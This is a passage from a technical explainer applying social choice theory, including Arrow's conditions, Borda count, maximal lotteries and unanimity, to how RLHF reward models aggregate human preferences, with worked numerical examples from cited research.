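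Researchers also report cycles in a single judge's preferences, which don't come from disagreement between people. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) found them in 4.7% of testable cases when GPT-4o judged long answers and in 15.3% when Gemini 2.5 did. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that such cycles can arise when one model alternates between several consistent rankings. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) constructed its cyclic test examples by changing the criterion from one comparison to the next, for instance from honesty to helpfulness.

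The distinction matters when developers clean their data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes correcting or down-weighting labels that form cycles contradicting a trusted reward model. This is sensible when one annotator has made a mistake, but it would also erase a real cycle among people who disagree.

A developer whose model answers millions of prompts can't assume that cycles never occur, but the harm from each one is limited. In a three-way cycle, a person with a consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three majorities, so the three majority shares add up to at most 200% and the smallest is at most two-thirds. If the developer picks the response that loses by the narrowest majority, at most two-thirds of people prefer the response that beats it. When the cycle comes from near-ties, that share is only slightly more than half.

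### Preferences that rule out cycles

Restricting the domain means assuming that people's preferences follow a pattern that rules out cycles. Stanford's textbook chapter gives single-peaked preferences as the standard example. Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be placed on a line so that each person has a favourite point and likes options less the further they are from it on either side. Preferences over answer length might work this way, with some people wanting a short answer, some a medium one and some a long one, but nobody liking the medium one least.

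Single-peaked preferences prevent majority cycles. Suppose majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Any two majorities of the same group share at least one member, so somebody prefers both A to B and B to C, and therefore ranks C last. By the same reasoning, somebody ranks A last and somebody ranks B last. But with single-peaked preferences, nobody ranks the middle one of any three options last, so the cycle is impossible.

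Chatbot responses usually differ in several ways at once. Dai and Fleisig model a person's utility as a weighted sum of a response's features. Majority cycles can't occur in this model when there is only one feature, since each person wants either more or less of it, but they can occur with two. In the table below, A is funny and brief, B is serious and detailed, and C is serious and brief.

| Annotator | Weight on humour | Weight on detail | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C | Ranking |
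|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | ABC |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | BCA |
| 3 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −2 | 0 | CAB |

Each annotator's utility is linear, yet together they produce the original Condorcet cycle.

Whether a large population does the same depends on how the weights vary between people. If they are spread symmetrically around an average, as in a normal distribution, then the majority agrees with a person who has the average weights on any two responses. That person's utility function is therefore a reward model that matches every majority preference, however many responses there are. This isn't guaranteed if the weights are spread asymmetrically. A developer would therefore need evidence about how people's weights are distributed, as well as a good set of features, before dropping the requirement of unrestricted domain.

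### Maximal lotteries

A designer can instead keep unrestricted domain and give up the ranking. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) argues that alignment methods should emulate voting rules that return probabilities, so that a model chooses at random when majorities conflict.

To define a maximal lottery, let m(x, y) be the share of people who prefer x to y minus the share who prefer y to x. Imagine a game in which two players each choose a response without seeing the other's choice. If the first chooses x and the second chooses y, the first player gains m(x, y) and the second loses the same amount, which makes it a zero-sum game. A lottery p gives each response x a probability p(x), and it is maximal if

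Σₓ p(x) · m(x, y) ≥ 0 for every response y

A maximal lottery is a way of choosing a response at random such that no single response beats it on average. A standard theorem of game theory guarantees that at least one maximal lottery always exists, even when the majorities form a cycle.

In the three-annotator cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by a margin of 1/3. Against A, the lottery gains 1/3 when it draws C and loses 1/3 when it draws B, so p(C) must be at least p(B). Against B, p(A) must be at least p(C), and against C, p(B) must be at least p(A). The three probabilities are therefore equal, so each is 1/3.

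The probabilities change with the size of the groups. Suppose 40% of people rank the responses ABC, 35% rank them BCA and 25% rank them CAB. The majorities still form a cycle: 65% prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C and 60% prefer C to A. By the formula Pásztor and colleagues give for this kind of population, the maximal lottery chooses A with probability 50%, B with 20% and C with 30%. A Bradley-Terry reward model trained equally on all three pairs would put B first, because B has the highest average support. The lottery makes B the least likely choice because, in a three-way cycle, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, and the vote between A and C is the closest.

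These probabilities don't match the groups' sizes. C, the smallest group's favourite, is more likely to be chosen than B, the favourite of a larger group. The probabilities would match if a randomly drawn annotator chose the response. When there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always chooses it, so a minority that prefers another response has no chance of getting it. In another example from Liu and colleagues, three responses form a cycle, but a fourth beats each of them, with 53%, 52% and 51% of the vote, so the maximal lottery always chooses the fourth.

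### Nash learning from human feedback

Google DeepMind's Nash learning from human feedback trains a language model towards a maximal lottery. Developers first train a preference model that estimates, for a prompt and two responses y and y′, the probability P(y ≻ y′) that a person would prefer y. Because this model compares the responses directly, it can predict that most people prefer response A to B, B to C and C to A.

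The language model then plays the game above against an opponent that also generates responses. Write P(π ≻ π′) for the probability that a person prefers a response from model π to one from model π′, averaged over prompts. Training looks for

max over π, min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′)

so that π does as well as possible against its strongest opponent. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can improve its result by changing its behaviour alone. A margin is just 2P − 1, so for each prompt the equilibrium is a maximal lottery. In practice both players also pay a penalty for drifting from the starting model π₀, as in RLHF, so the trained model only approximates the lottery.

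In principle, this solution doesn't depend on which pairs developers happened to sample, although the preference model still has to predict people's choices well. Halpern and colleagues report in their survey that Nash learning has an optimal guarantee on average utility. Pásztor and colleagues compared Nash learning with reward-based training on a small language model with about 0.5 billion parameters. The Nash-trained version won 61% of comparisons scored by the preference model. This evidence is modest because the same preference model had guided the training and people did not judge the final outputs.

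Giving up a scalar score makes the system harder to use. A reward model can rank 100 candidate responses with 100 scores, while a preference model would need 4,950 comparisons to cover every pair, and the results might still contain a cycle.

With random choice, the same user may also ask the same question twice and get different replies, which Pásztor and colleagues consider undesirable where consistency and reliability are critical. When the three groups are equal, a user who likes A best has a one-in-three chance of getting it on the first try, a 56% chance of seeing it at least once in two tries, and a 70% chance in three. Over many conversations, the share of each reply will come close to its probability in the lottery, but this does little for a user who asks only once.

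Pásztor and colleagues propose a method that keeps the preference model but needs less randomness. A "leader" gives the first response, and a "follower" takes that response as input and is meant to produce one that people would prefer to it. If the user keeps asking for improvements, the follower moves through the cycle, so everyone sees their favourite within three responses. In the population split 40–35–25, without a penalty for drifting, the leader always starts with A, the largest group's favourite, even though 60% of people prefer C to A.

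## Independence of irrelevant alternatives

A designer who wants a collective ranking for every possible set of preferences has to give up another of Arrow's conditions. Standard RLHF gives up independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Whether this is a serious loss depends partly on what "IIA" means. Researchers also use the name for a claim about how people choose, and Arrow's condition is easy to confuse with one about duplicate options.

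### Conditions that share or border on the name

Arrow's IIA applies when people's opinions change but the list of responses stays the same. If some people change their minds about response C but everyone still ranks A and B as before, the collective ranking of A and B must not change.

Duncan Luce's condition, which researchers often also call IIA, holds if the ratio between the probabilities of choosing A and B is the same whatever else is on offer. Under this condition, someone who picks A twice as often as B from a list of two also picks A twice as often as B from a list of ten. Luce's condition describes behaviour, so evidence can refute it, whereas Arrow's condition is a requirement for a rule. The Bradley-Terry model is the two-option case of a formula that always satisfies Luce's condition. In the general formula, the probability of choosing response y from a list is e^(r(y)) divided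 by the sum of e^r over the whole list, so the ratio for A and B is e^(r(A) − r(B)) in every list.

A method is robust to clones if adding a clone to the list barely changes the scores of the other responses. A clone is an option so similar to an existing one, such as a paraphrase, that people feel much the same about both. Arrow's IIA doesn't cover additions, because it compares two sets of opinions about the same options. But Peitler and Schlag (2024) point out in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* that Arrow also assumed what they call menu independence, which means that the collective ranking of the available options doesn't depend on which others are available. Robustness to clones is narrower, since it covers only additions that nearly duplicate something already on the list.

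### Why reward models rank by Borda count

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof of the earlier result that Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by Borda count. Suppose developers know the share of annotators P(y ≻ z) who prefer y to z for every pair on a list, every pair counts equally, and each response can have any score. Write d for r(y) − r(z). The pair's contribution to the loss is

−P(y ≻ z) · log σ(d) − (1 − P(y ≻ z)) · log(1 − σ(d))

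Raising r(y) changes this at the rate σ(d) − P(y ≻ z), which is the predicted share minus the true one. When the loss is at its minimum, these rates must add up to zero for each response y, so

Σ σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ P(y ≻ z)

where both sums run over all the other responses z. The right-hand side is y's Borda count divided by the number of annotators. Now add ½ to each side, as if y were also compared with itself. The left-hand side becomes F(r(y)), where F(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(z)) over the whole list. F is the same function for every response, and it increases with t. A response therefore has a higher score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda count.

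A small example shows how this violates Arrow's IIA. Three annotators rank the responses ABC and two rank them BCA. The two then move C to last place, making their ranking BAC.

| Rankings | Borda count of A | Borda count of B | Borda count of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × ABC, 2 × BCA | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| 3 × ABC, 2 × BAC | 8 | 7 | 0 |

A now scores higher than B, although nobody has changed their preference between the two. Before the change, the best Bradley-Terry fit scores B about 0.31 above A and predicts that 58% of annotators prefer B to A, when 60% actually prefer A. After the change, C loses every comparison, so its score falls without limit and A's score settles about 0.41 above B's. Reinforcement learning then magnifies these gaps.

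Actual reward models match the Borda count only roughly, because developers have few comparisons for each pair and fit one network to all prompts. But the result explains what kind of answer RLHF tends to favour. Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda count rewards broad acceptability, so a compromise can beat a response with both strong supporters and strong opponents. Critics say the rule favours bland answers, and its worst-case loss of average utility is larger than a maximal lottery's.

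Developers can change the voting rule without changing the loss. Many developers take a majority vote on each pair and train only on the winning label. According to Halpern and colleagues, this produces the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many others they beat in majority votes. In the example, A beats both B and C whatever the two annotators think of C, so it comes first in both cases.

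But the Copeland rule also violates Arrow's IIA. In the Condorcet cycle of ABC, BCA and CAB, each response wins one majority vote, so all three tie. If the annotator who ranks them CAB moves C to last place, A wins two votes and B wins one. A is now ahead of B, though again nobody has changed how they rank those two.

### Choosing from longer lists

Luce's condition becomes a problem when annotators pick a favourite from three or more responses. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong et al., 2024) illustrates this with a model that guesses people's favourite pet. Half the population loves dogs and half loves cats, so "dog" and "cat" each get 50% of the choices. If "feline" joins the list, dog lovers still choose "dog", but cat lovers split between two words for the same animal, so the shares become 50%, 25% and 25%. Luce's condition requires "dog" and "cat" to keep equal shares, which would mean a third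 for each word. The condition fails because the data pool people with different tastes, even if each person's choices are reasonable.

Training on such choices can give the less popular kind of response a higher reward. Suppose 60% of people want one kind of response and 40% want another, and each list contains two responses of the popular kind and one of the other. The two popular responses get 30% of the choices each, and the other response gets 40%. The fitted reward for the less popular kind is then higher by log(40/30), or 0.29. If annotators had compared one response of each kind, the reward for the popular kind would have been higher by log(60/40), or 0.41.

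Xu and colleagues proved that, as the data grow, a language model trained this way comes to produce almost only the less popular kind of response. This happens whenever the share of people who prefer the popular kind is smaller than its average share of the responses in lists that contain both kinds. For example, if the starting model writes the popular kind 80% of the time and each list has four responses, that average share is 66%, so a 60% majority loses. Perversely, the more often the starting model writes what most people want, the more those responses split the majority's support.

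To test this, the researchers trained reward models on answers to the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 wrote brief answers and GPT-4 wrote more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, who chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time. A reward model trained on pairs picked the preferred answer in around 70% of test cases. When each list had one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, accuracy fell below 50%, and the reward model tended to score the GPT-3.5 answers higher. The experiment used one prompt and no human annotators, but the result is expected, because three GPT-4 answers sharing 70% of the choices get about 23% each, less than the 30% for the lone GPT-3.5 answer.

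Xu and colleagues suggest that developers could convert choices from longer lists into pairs, though they warn that this may have other flaws. The conversion works if annotators rank the whole list, because 70% of them then place each GPT-4 answer above the GPT-3.5 answer. It doesn't work if annotators name only a favourite and developers record it as beating each of the others. Each GPT-4 answer would then beat the GPT-3.5 answer in 23% of lists, lose to it in 30%, and not be compared with it in the rest.

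Some training methods fail even with pairs. Inclusive learning, which is meant to make a model's output reflect the spread of opinion, treats the model's probabilities as the scores. If 60% of people prefer one kind of response and 40% prefer another, it aims to make each response of the popular kind 1.5 times as likely as each response of the other kind. But if there are 10 possible responses of the popular kind and 100 of the other, the popular kind makes up only 13% of the output. Xu and colleagues expect this to favour long answers, because there are more ways to word them.

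### Near-duplicate responses

Standard RLHF is not robust to clones, even though it compares responses in pairs. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves this with a population in which 40% of people rank the responses ABC, 30% rank them CAB and 30% rank them BCA. Each person's favourite has a utility of log 100, their second choice log 10 and their last choice 0. People choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, so they pick their favourite over their second choice 91% of the time. The table shows the share of comparisons in which each response is chosen over each of the others, with a comparison against itself counted as a half.

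| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total | Total with a copy of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 1.59 | 2.04 |
| B | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 1.41 | 1.91 |

At first, A has the highest total and therefore the highest reward. Adding an exact copy of C raises each response's total by its share against C. B gains 0.64 and A only 0.45, so B takes the lead. Because A and B have changed places, the reward of at least one of them must have changed by a nonzero amount. Robustness to clones requires such changes to shrink towards zero as the new response gets closer to an existing one. Here a reward changes even though the new response is an exact copy, so standard reward learning is not robust to clones.

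Developers can merge exact copies before training. Paraphrases are harder to handle, and Halpern and colleagues expect many of them because a language model's responses tend to cluster around a few answers. Switching to maximal lotteries solves the problem for exact copies but not for near-copies, which can still affect the result however close they are.

Procaccia and colleagues instead give each response a weight. They represent responses as points in a space, using an embedding, which is a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text. The weight w(y) is the fraction of the space that lies closer to y than to any other response on the list. Training then minimises

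−Σ w(y) · w(z) · P(y ≻ z) · log σ(r(y) − r(z)) + (μ/2) · Σ w(y) · r(y)²

where the first sum runs over all ordered pairs and μ sets a small penalty that keeps the scores finite.

Suppose three responses sit at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) of a square, with weights 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If a near-copy of the third response appears at (0.9, 1), the first two weights fall slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24, and the third response and its near-copy share the remaining 0.42. The near-copy also wins and loses about as often as the original, as long as people's opinions change gradually from one point to the next. The loss function therefore barely changes, and because it has a single, well-defined minimum, the scores that minimize it barely change either. In the 40–30–30 population, splitting C's weight between its two copies keeps A in first place.

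Procaccia and colleagues tried both methods on descriptions of Paris written by GPT-4o-mini, which also simulated three types of annotator with different levels of interest in food, art and romance. With standard training, adding near-copies changed the highest-scoring topic from romance to art. With the weighted loss, each topic's score stayed roughly the same. The researchers built the dataset to contain clones, and they say the experiment doesn't show how common clones are in practice.

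The weighted method works only as well as its measure of similarity. An embedding might place "He won the prize" close to "He never won the prize" because they share most of their words, even though people's opinions of them would differ sharply. The weights also depend on how much of the space the developer counts as possible responses. An eccentric answer with no close neighbours gets a large weight, even if the model would almost never write it. Halpern and colleagues observe that developers no longer have to find duplicates but do have to specify when two responses count as close.

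### What other options reveal about preferences

The usual argument for Arrow's IIA is that it prevents spoilers. Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, gives an example based on the 2016 Republican primaries. Of the voters, 40% rank Trump first, then Kasich, then Rubio. Another 35% rank Kasich first, then Trump, and 25% rank Rubio first, then Kasich. Although 60% of voters prefer Kasich to Trump, Trump wins on first preferences because Rubio draws some away from Kasich. A rule that satisfies IIA must ignore Rubio's position when comparing Trump and Kasich. The argument seems even stronger for RLHF, where a response may be on the list only because a language model generated it. Annotators' opinions of that response seem a poor reason to change the order of two others.

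The argument against IIA is that people's opinions of other options contain information about strength of preference. Peitler and Schlag cite Pearce's example of a choice between two outcomes for five kindergarten children. In the first, four children get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. In the second, those four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. Four of the five children prefer the first outcome. Recognizing that their preference is trivial requires knowing how each child would compare losing a toy with something much worse, such as dying. IIA excludes that information if none of the four dies in either outcome on offer.

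Maskin shows that even plain rankings contain some of this information. Suppose an observer knows nothing in advance that distinguishes options A, B and C, so any assignment of a person's three utilities to them is equally likely. If the person ranks C between A and B, the utility gap between A and B is the difference between the highest and lowest utilities. If C comes first or last, A and B are adjacent and the gap is smaller. If the utilities are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the expected gap is 0.5 in the first case and 0.25 in the second.

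In the earlier example of five annotators, the three who rank the responses ABC have an expected gap of 0.25 each in A's favour, or 0.75 in total. The two who rank them BCA have an expected gap of 0.5 each in B's favour, or 1 in total, so B should come first. If those two move C to last place, their total falls to 0.5 and A should come first. The Borda count makes the same switch. This requires assuming that one place in somebody's ranking is worth as much as one place in anyone else's. Arrow would not have accepted that comparison between people.

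Maskin therefore proposes a weaker condition, modified IIA. It allows the collective ranking of two options to depend on how each person ranks them and on how many other options the person places between them. *Agenda manipulation-proofness, stalemates, and redundant elicitation in preference aggregation* (2022) identifies it with an earlier condition that Hansson called strong positionalist independence.

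Maskin proved that the Borda count is the only rule that satisfies modified IIA, unrestricted domain, and several other conditions, including treating all people alike, treating all options alike, and never ranking an option lower because someone has come to like it more. His proof assumes infinitely many voters. *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) extends the result to finite groups by adding a condition that small changes in preferences should not have an excessive effect.

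With only three candidates, some of Maskin's other conditions are needed to single out the Borda count. Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, constructed three-candidate rules that satisfy modified IIA and other reasonable conditions but are far from Borda. *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (Gendler, 2024) proves that with four or more candidates, only the Borda count satisfies unrestricted domain, modified IIA, unanimity and equal treatment of voters and candidates. RLHF usually has far more than three possible responses, so a developer who accepts these conditions has a good argument for the Borda count, which standard training already approximates.

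Restricting the rankings people can have is unlikely to make the Borda count satisfy Arrow's original IIA condition. The sets of rankings on which it does are small and allow only a few possible winners, according to *Arrow's single peaked domains, richness, and domains for plurality* (2024). Collecting scores instead of rankings may not help either, because rescaling everyone's scores to run from 0 to 1 makes the result depend on each person's best and worst options.

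### What to require when a model supplies the options

Maskin argues that modified IIA is still strong enough to prevent spoilers, meaning candidates who split first-place votes. But it does not prevent clones from changing the winner. Suppose five annotators rank the responses ABC and two rank them BCA. The Borda counts are 10 for A, 9 for B and 2 for C, so A wins. Now add a paraphrase of C that everyone ranks just below the original. A's count rises to 15 and B's to 16, so B wins. Modified IIA permits this because the two annotators who prefer B to A now place two responses between them instead of one.

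The extra response is not evidence that those annotators feel more strongly. Maskin assumes that nothing distinguishes the options in advance. That is true of responses a model generates independently for the same prompt, as long as nobody has read them. Once a developer can see that one response paraphrases another, the assumption fails, and counting both exaggerates the gap between B and A.

The number of paraphrases matters because a reward model scores each response by how often it would beat a typical response in the training data. With the same seven annotators, A ranks above B only if versions of C make up less than three-sevenths of the responses, or about 43%. The ranking still depends on this share when developers draw a larger sample from one language model, because the larger sample only estimates more precisely how often that model produces each response. Those frequencies reflect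 the model's earlier training as well as anything the annotators want. Adding responses from another model, or from a later stage of training, changes the proportions and can reverse the ranking of A and B even if no annotator's preferences change.

Arrow's IIA would remove this dependence, but its drawbacks outweigh that benefit. It binds in RLHF because a developer who wants a collective ranking for all possible preferences can satisfy it only by violating unanimity or accepting a dictator. It would also prevent the developer from using other comparisons as evidence of how strongly people prefer one response to another. And it fits badly with the purpose of a reward model, which is to use people's judgments of some responses to score others. Annotators never directly compare most pairs of possible responses, so a method that relied only on direct comparisons could not rank the responses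 in those pairs.

Robustness to clones is the more sensible requirement. It targets the accident of sampling that makes IIA attractive, and it leaves developers free to use real information about strength of preference. It is also compatible with most of Arrow's conditions. The weighted loss of Procaccia and colleagues still produces a ranking and has no dictator. With complete data and unrestricted scores, it also respects unanimity, because if everyone prefers y to z, y does at least as well as z against every other response, whatever the weights. It does assume that opinions change gradually between similar responses, but this is a mild restriction on preferences if the measure of similarity is good.

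Luce's condition is a description of choice rather than an ideal, and it poorly describes how a mixed population chooses from a list with duplicates. Developers can avoid the worst effects of this mismatch by collecting pairwise comparisons or full rankings.

Developers can check the effect of clones by repeating the Paris test on their own data. They would add paraphrases of some responses, collect or simulate the extra comparisons, retrain the reward model, and see whether the other responses change order. They would still have to decide what counts as a paraphrase, and annotators are probably a better guide than an embedding. If two responses are preferred to the same alternatives at about the same rates, they are duplicates for ranking, however different their wording. Checking this takes many comparisons per response, and Procaccia and colleagues note that in practice a response may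 appear in only one. They suggest first grouping responses that share important features, so that each group has enough comparisons to judge.

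## Unanimity and the absence of a dictator

A designer who gives up IIA can still hope to keep unanimity and the absence of a dictator. Every standard voting rule satisfies both, but a reward model trained in the usual way can violate unanimity, and Arrow's ban on dictators is too weak to prevent the kinds of unequal influence that occur in RLHF.

### Linear social choice

Bradley-Terry training respects unanimity if it can set each response's score independently, because it then ranks responses by Borda count. Real reward models compute scores from features of the text, so changing the score of one response changes the scores of others.

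Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) introduced a simple model of this restriction, called linear social choice, in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*. As in Dai and Fleisig's model, person i's utility from response y is a weighted sum of the response's features, θᵢ · φ(y), where φ(y) lists the feature values and θᵢ lists the person's weights. Training must produce one list of weights θ for everybody, which gives each response the reward r(y) = θ · φ(y). This matches a reward model whose developers freeze a language model's internal features and train only a final layer.

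Ge and colleagues consider any method that chooses θ to minimise

Σ n(y ≻ z) · ℓ(r(z) − r(y))

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs, n(y ≻ z) is the number of annotators who prefer y to z, and ℓ is a penalty. The Bradley-Terry model uses ℓ(t) = log(1 + e^t). Their theorem covers every penalty that is strictly convex, or convex and never decreasing, as long as it somewhere falls below its value at zero. For each such penalty, there are responses and annotators for which the fitted reward model ranks a pair against the wish of every annotator. The theorem assumes that everyone has ranked every response, so collecting more comparisons would not help. The published proof contains an incorrect parameter value, but Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, note that it can be corrected.

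### How a unanimous preference loses

This happens under the Bradley-Terry model in a case with four responses and three annotators. Annotators 1 and 2 each give detail and clarity a weight of 1. Annotator 3 dislikes detail, giving it a weight of −2, but also gives clarity a weight of 1.

| Response | Detail | Clarity | Utility for annotators 1 and 2 | Utility for annotator 3 | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
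| A | 3 | 3 | 6 | −3 | 0.87 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | −2 | 0.44 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.015 |

D is a slightly clearer version of C, and all three annotators prefer it. If each annotator compares all six pairs, a weight of 0.444 on detail and −0.155 on clarity minimises the loss. The reward model therefore penalises clarity, which all three annotators like, and ranks C above D.

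The negative weight on clarity comes from the other comparisons. B beats C and D by two votes to one, which calls for a positive weight on detail. But A has three times as much detail as B, so a weight of 0.444 on detail alone would predict that 79% of people prefer A to C, when only two-thirds do. A is by far the clearest, so a penalty on clarity lowers that prediction to 70%. The comparison of C with D favors a positive weight on clarity, but weakly, because their clarity differs by only 0.1. Changing the weight on clarity from −0.155 to +0.155 would reduce that pair's contribution to the loss by about 2%.

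With unrestricted scores, the same data put D 1.14 points above C. The linear model can't do this without also changing A's score.

The gap between C and D is tiny, but the weight on clarity applies to every possible response. Of two equally detailed responses with clarity 3 and 0, the reward model scores the unclear one 0.46 higher. If λ, the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, is 0.1, reinforcement learning multiplies the odds of the unclear response by about 100.

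In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) compare the mechanism to a limited budget. When annotators disagree, large differences in reward raise the loss because they make the minority's choices look very improbable. Training therefore limits these differences and allocates them where they reduce the loss most, to common kinds of comparison and to responses that are far apart. As a result, the learned reward can fail to reflect a unanimous preference between similar responses.

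### Richer reward models

More features make such failures easier to avoid. Nasipuri and colleagues show that a linear reward with d features can reproduce any ranking of up to d + 1 responses, as long as the responses' feature vectors are in general position, which rules out coincidences such as three responses on a line. But the same weights apply to every prompt, so a large dataset soon exceeds this limit.

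Features that are too coarse cause a simpler failure, because two responses with identical features get the same reward even if everyone prefers one of them. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, warn that finer features, which tell more responses apart, can also reveal more majority cycles, which no set of scores can fit. But unanimous preferences never form a cycle when each person's ranking is consistent. Some set of scores therefore always respects them all, so the risk of majority cycles doesn't justify violating unanimity.

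Replacing the linear formula with a more flexible one doesn't guarantee unanimity either. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that the failure persists for polynomials of any fixed degree, even with two features and three annotators. Their counterexample needs more responses as the degree rises, from 8 for degree 2 to 112 for degree 10. They proved a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer, a fixed width and suitably bounded parameters. They conjecture that it extends to deeper networks and transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

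### Ways to enforce unanimity

Training only on each pair's majority label doesn't guarantee unanimity. Ge and colleagues proved that in linear social choice, every rule that uses only the direction of each majority can violate it. Such a rule treats a 51% majority the same as a unanimous one. When no list of weights fits all the majorities, the rule has to overrule at least one, and that one may be unanimous.

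Their alternative, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, fills the collective ranking from the top. For each place, it considers the remaining responses in Copeland order, from most majority wins to fewest. It takes the first one that some list of weights can put there while respecting every unanimous preference and the places already filled. The rule guarantees unanimity and reproduces the ranking that majorities support whenever a linear reward can express it. In the example above, it returns ABDC, the ranking of annotators 1 and 2.

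Applying the rule to m responses may require solving on the order of m² optimisation problems. Developers also need to know which preferences are unanimous, but they can only estimate this when each annotator judges a few pairs. The rule also assumes that every annotator's ranking fits the linear model. If that is false, there may be no weights that respect all the unanimous preferences, and Nasipuri and colleagues point out that the rule then returns nothing.

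Hollender and Kraiczy keep the standard loss and change the data. They represent each comparison as the vector difference between the two responses' features. If these vectors cover all directions evenly and have equal lengths, and at least two annotators have different directions of preference, the learned linear reward always respects unanimity. This guarantee covers every possible response, including those absent from the data, and holds for the Bradley-Terry loss and many others.

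This holds because the data are symmetric, so for weights θ of a given length, an annotator's loss depends only on the angle between θ and that annotator's own weights. If θ opposed a direction that every annotator favours, turning it towards that direction could bring it closer to every annotator's weights at once, so θ could not have been the best fit.

Developers can easily make the lengths equal by dividing each feature difference by its length before computing the loss. In the four-response example, this alone makes the weight on clarity positive. Covering directions evenly is harder and may require developers to reweight comparisons or collect new ones. Hollender and Kraiczy ran no experiments and do not estimate how many comparisons a real dataset would need. Their method can still contradict a ranking that majorities support. They question whether that is a fault, since strictly following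 majorities means switching from one group's weights to another's when the first group's share falls from 51% to 49%.

Nasipuri and colleagues instead add a separate correction to each response's linear reward. They choose the linear weights and the corrections together so that the corrected rewards respect every unanimous preference and as many majority preferences as cycles allow. Their method also keeps the corrections small and penalises pairs that the linear part gets wrong. A solution exists for any set of annotator preferences. But new responses have no corrections, so developers can use only the linear part, which is not guaranteed to respect unanimous preferences.

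### Violations in trained models

The best evidence on how often training reverses unanimous preferences comes from an experiment by Nasipuri and colleagues on the Habermas Machine dataset, in which groups of five people ranked four AI-written statements on a topic. They sampled 500 topics and fitted linear rewards to 768 frozen features. Bradley-Terry training reversed 2.24% of the unanimous preferences and their own method reversed 0.44%, so most of the reversals were avoidable with the same features.

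These figures come from the comparisons used for fitting, so they don't measure how either method performs on new responses. Unanimity among five people is also weaker than unanimity in a population. If 80% of people prefer one statement to another, a random group of five will all prefer it about a third of the time. Developers often train a reward model's features along with its final layer, which could make reversals more or less common, but there appears to be no published count of reversals for models trained this way.

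Thousands of annotators rarely all agree. Hollender and Kraiczy argue that unanimity matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles. A violation then means that one response can be more helpful, more honest and less harmful than another and still get a lower reward. Unanimity binds for a reward model with limited flexibility, since guaranteeing it requires changing the training method or controlling the data. It is still worth requiring, because when all the voters agree, no disagreement justifies overruling them.

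### Why "no dictator" is too weak

An annotator can have a lot of influence without being a dictator in Arrow's sense, who gets their way on every pair. Suppose several annotators compare ten responses, and one of them supplies 85% of the labels on every pair. With unrestricted scores, training ranks the responses by a Borda count weighted by each annotator's share of the labels. If this annotator ranks x just above y, x gets a lead of 0.85. If everyone else ranks y first and x last, y gets a lead of 0.15 × 9 = 1.35 and wins. The annotator is not a dictator, and would become one only with more than 90% of the labels.

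Anonymity is a stronger condition than the absence of a dictator. It requires that the result stay the same if any two people swap all their opinions. This rules out a dictator, because if the dictator prefers x to y and somebody else prefers y to x, swapping their opinions reverses the result. It also rules out the annotator with 85% of the labels. In principle anonymity is easy to satisfy, since the Borda count and most other familiar voting rules satisfy it.

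Removing names from the data doesn't make training anonymous in this sense, because the loss gives equal weight to each label, so people who supply more labels have more influence. Suppose 60 annotators prefer one kind of answer and 40 prefer another, but each of the 40 supplies twice as many labels. The smaller group then provides 80 of every 140 labels, or 57%, so its preference wins. Developers can correct this by giving each person's labels the same total weight.

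Even if everyone provides the same number of labels, their influence can be unequal when they judge different prompts. If one group labels all the political prompts and another all the coding prompts, the first group alone determines how the model talks about politics. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) found that when choices contain no noise, pooled training can have the same average effect as drawing one annotator at random and following that person's preferences. This requires each person's share of the labels to be the same for every query, which assigning prompts to annotators at random would achieve on average.

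### Recruitment and guidelines

Developers also influence the result by choosing whose labels to keep. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that removing the less consistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half rated harm about 13 points higher on a 100-point scale, so a filter meant to remove noise also made the standard stricter. Demographic and ideological traits explained little of the inconsistency.

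A company can drop annotators who often disagree with its own answers to test questions without violating anonymity, because it treats all annotators alike and swapping two people's opinions changes nothing. Yet the company's views can decide the outcome. Arrow's ban on dictators doesn't prevent this either, because the company isn't one of the annotators. Unanimity does exclude this sort of control, since the company violates it if every annotator prefers a response and the company's guidelines override that preference.

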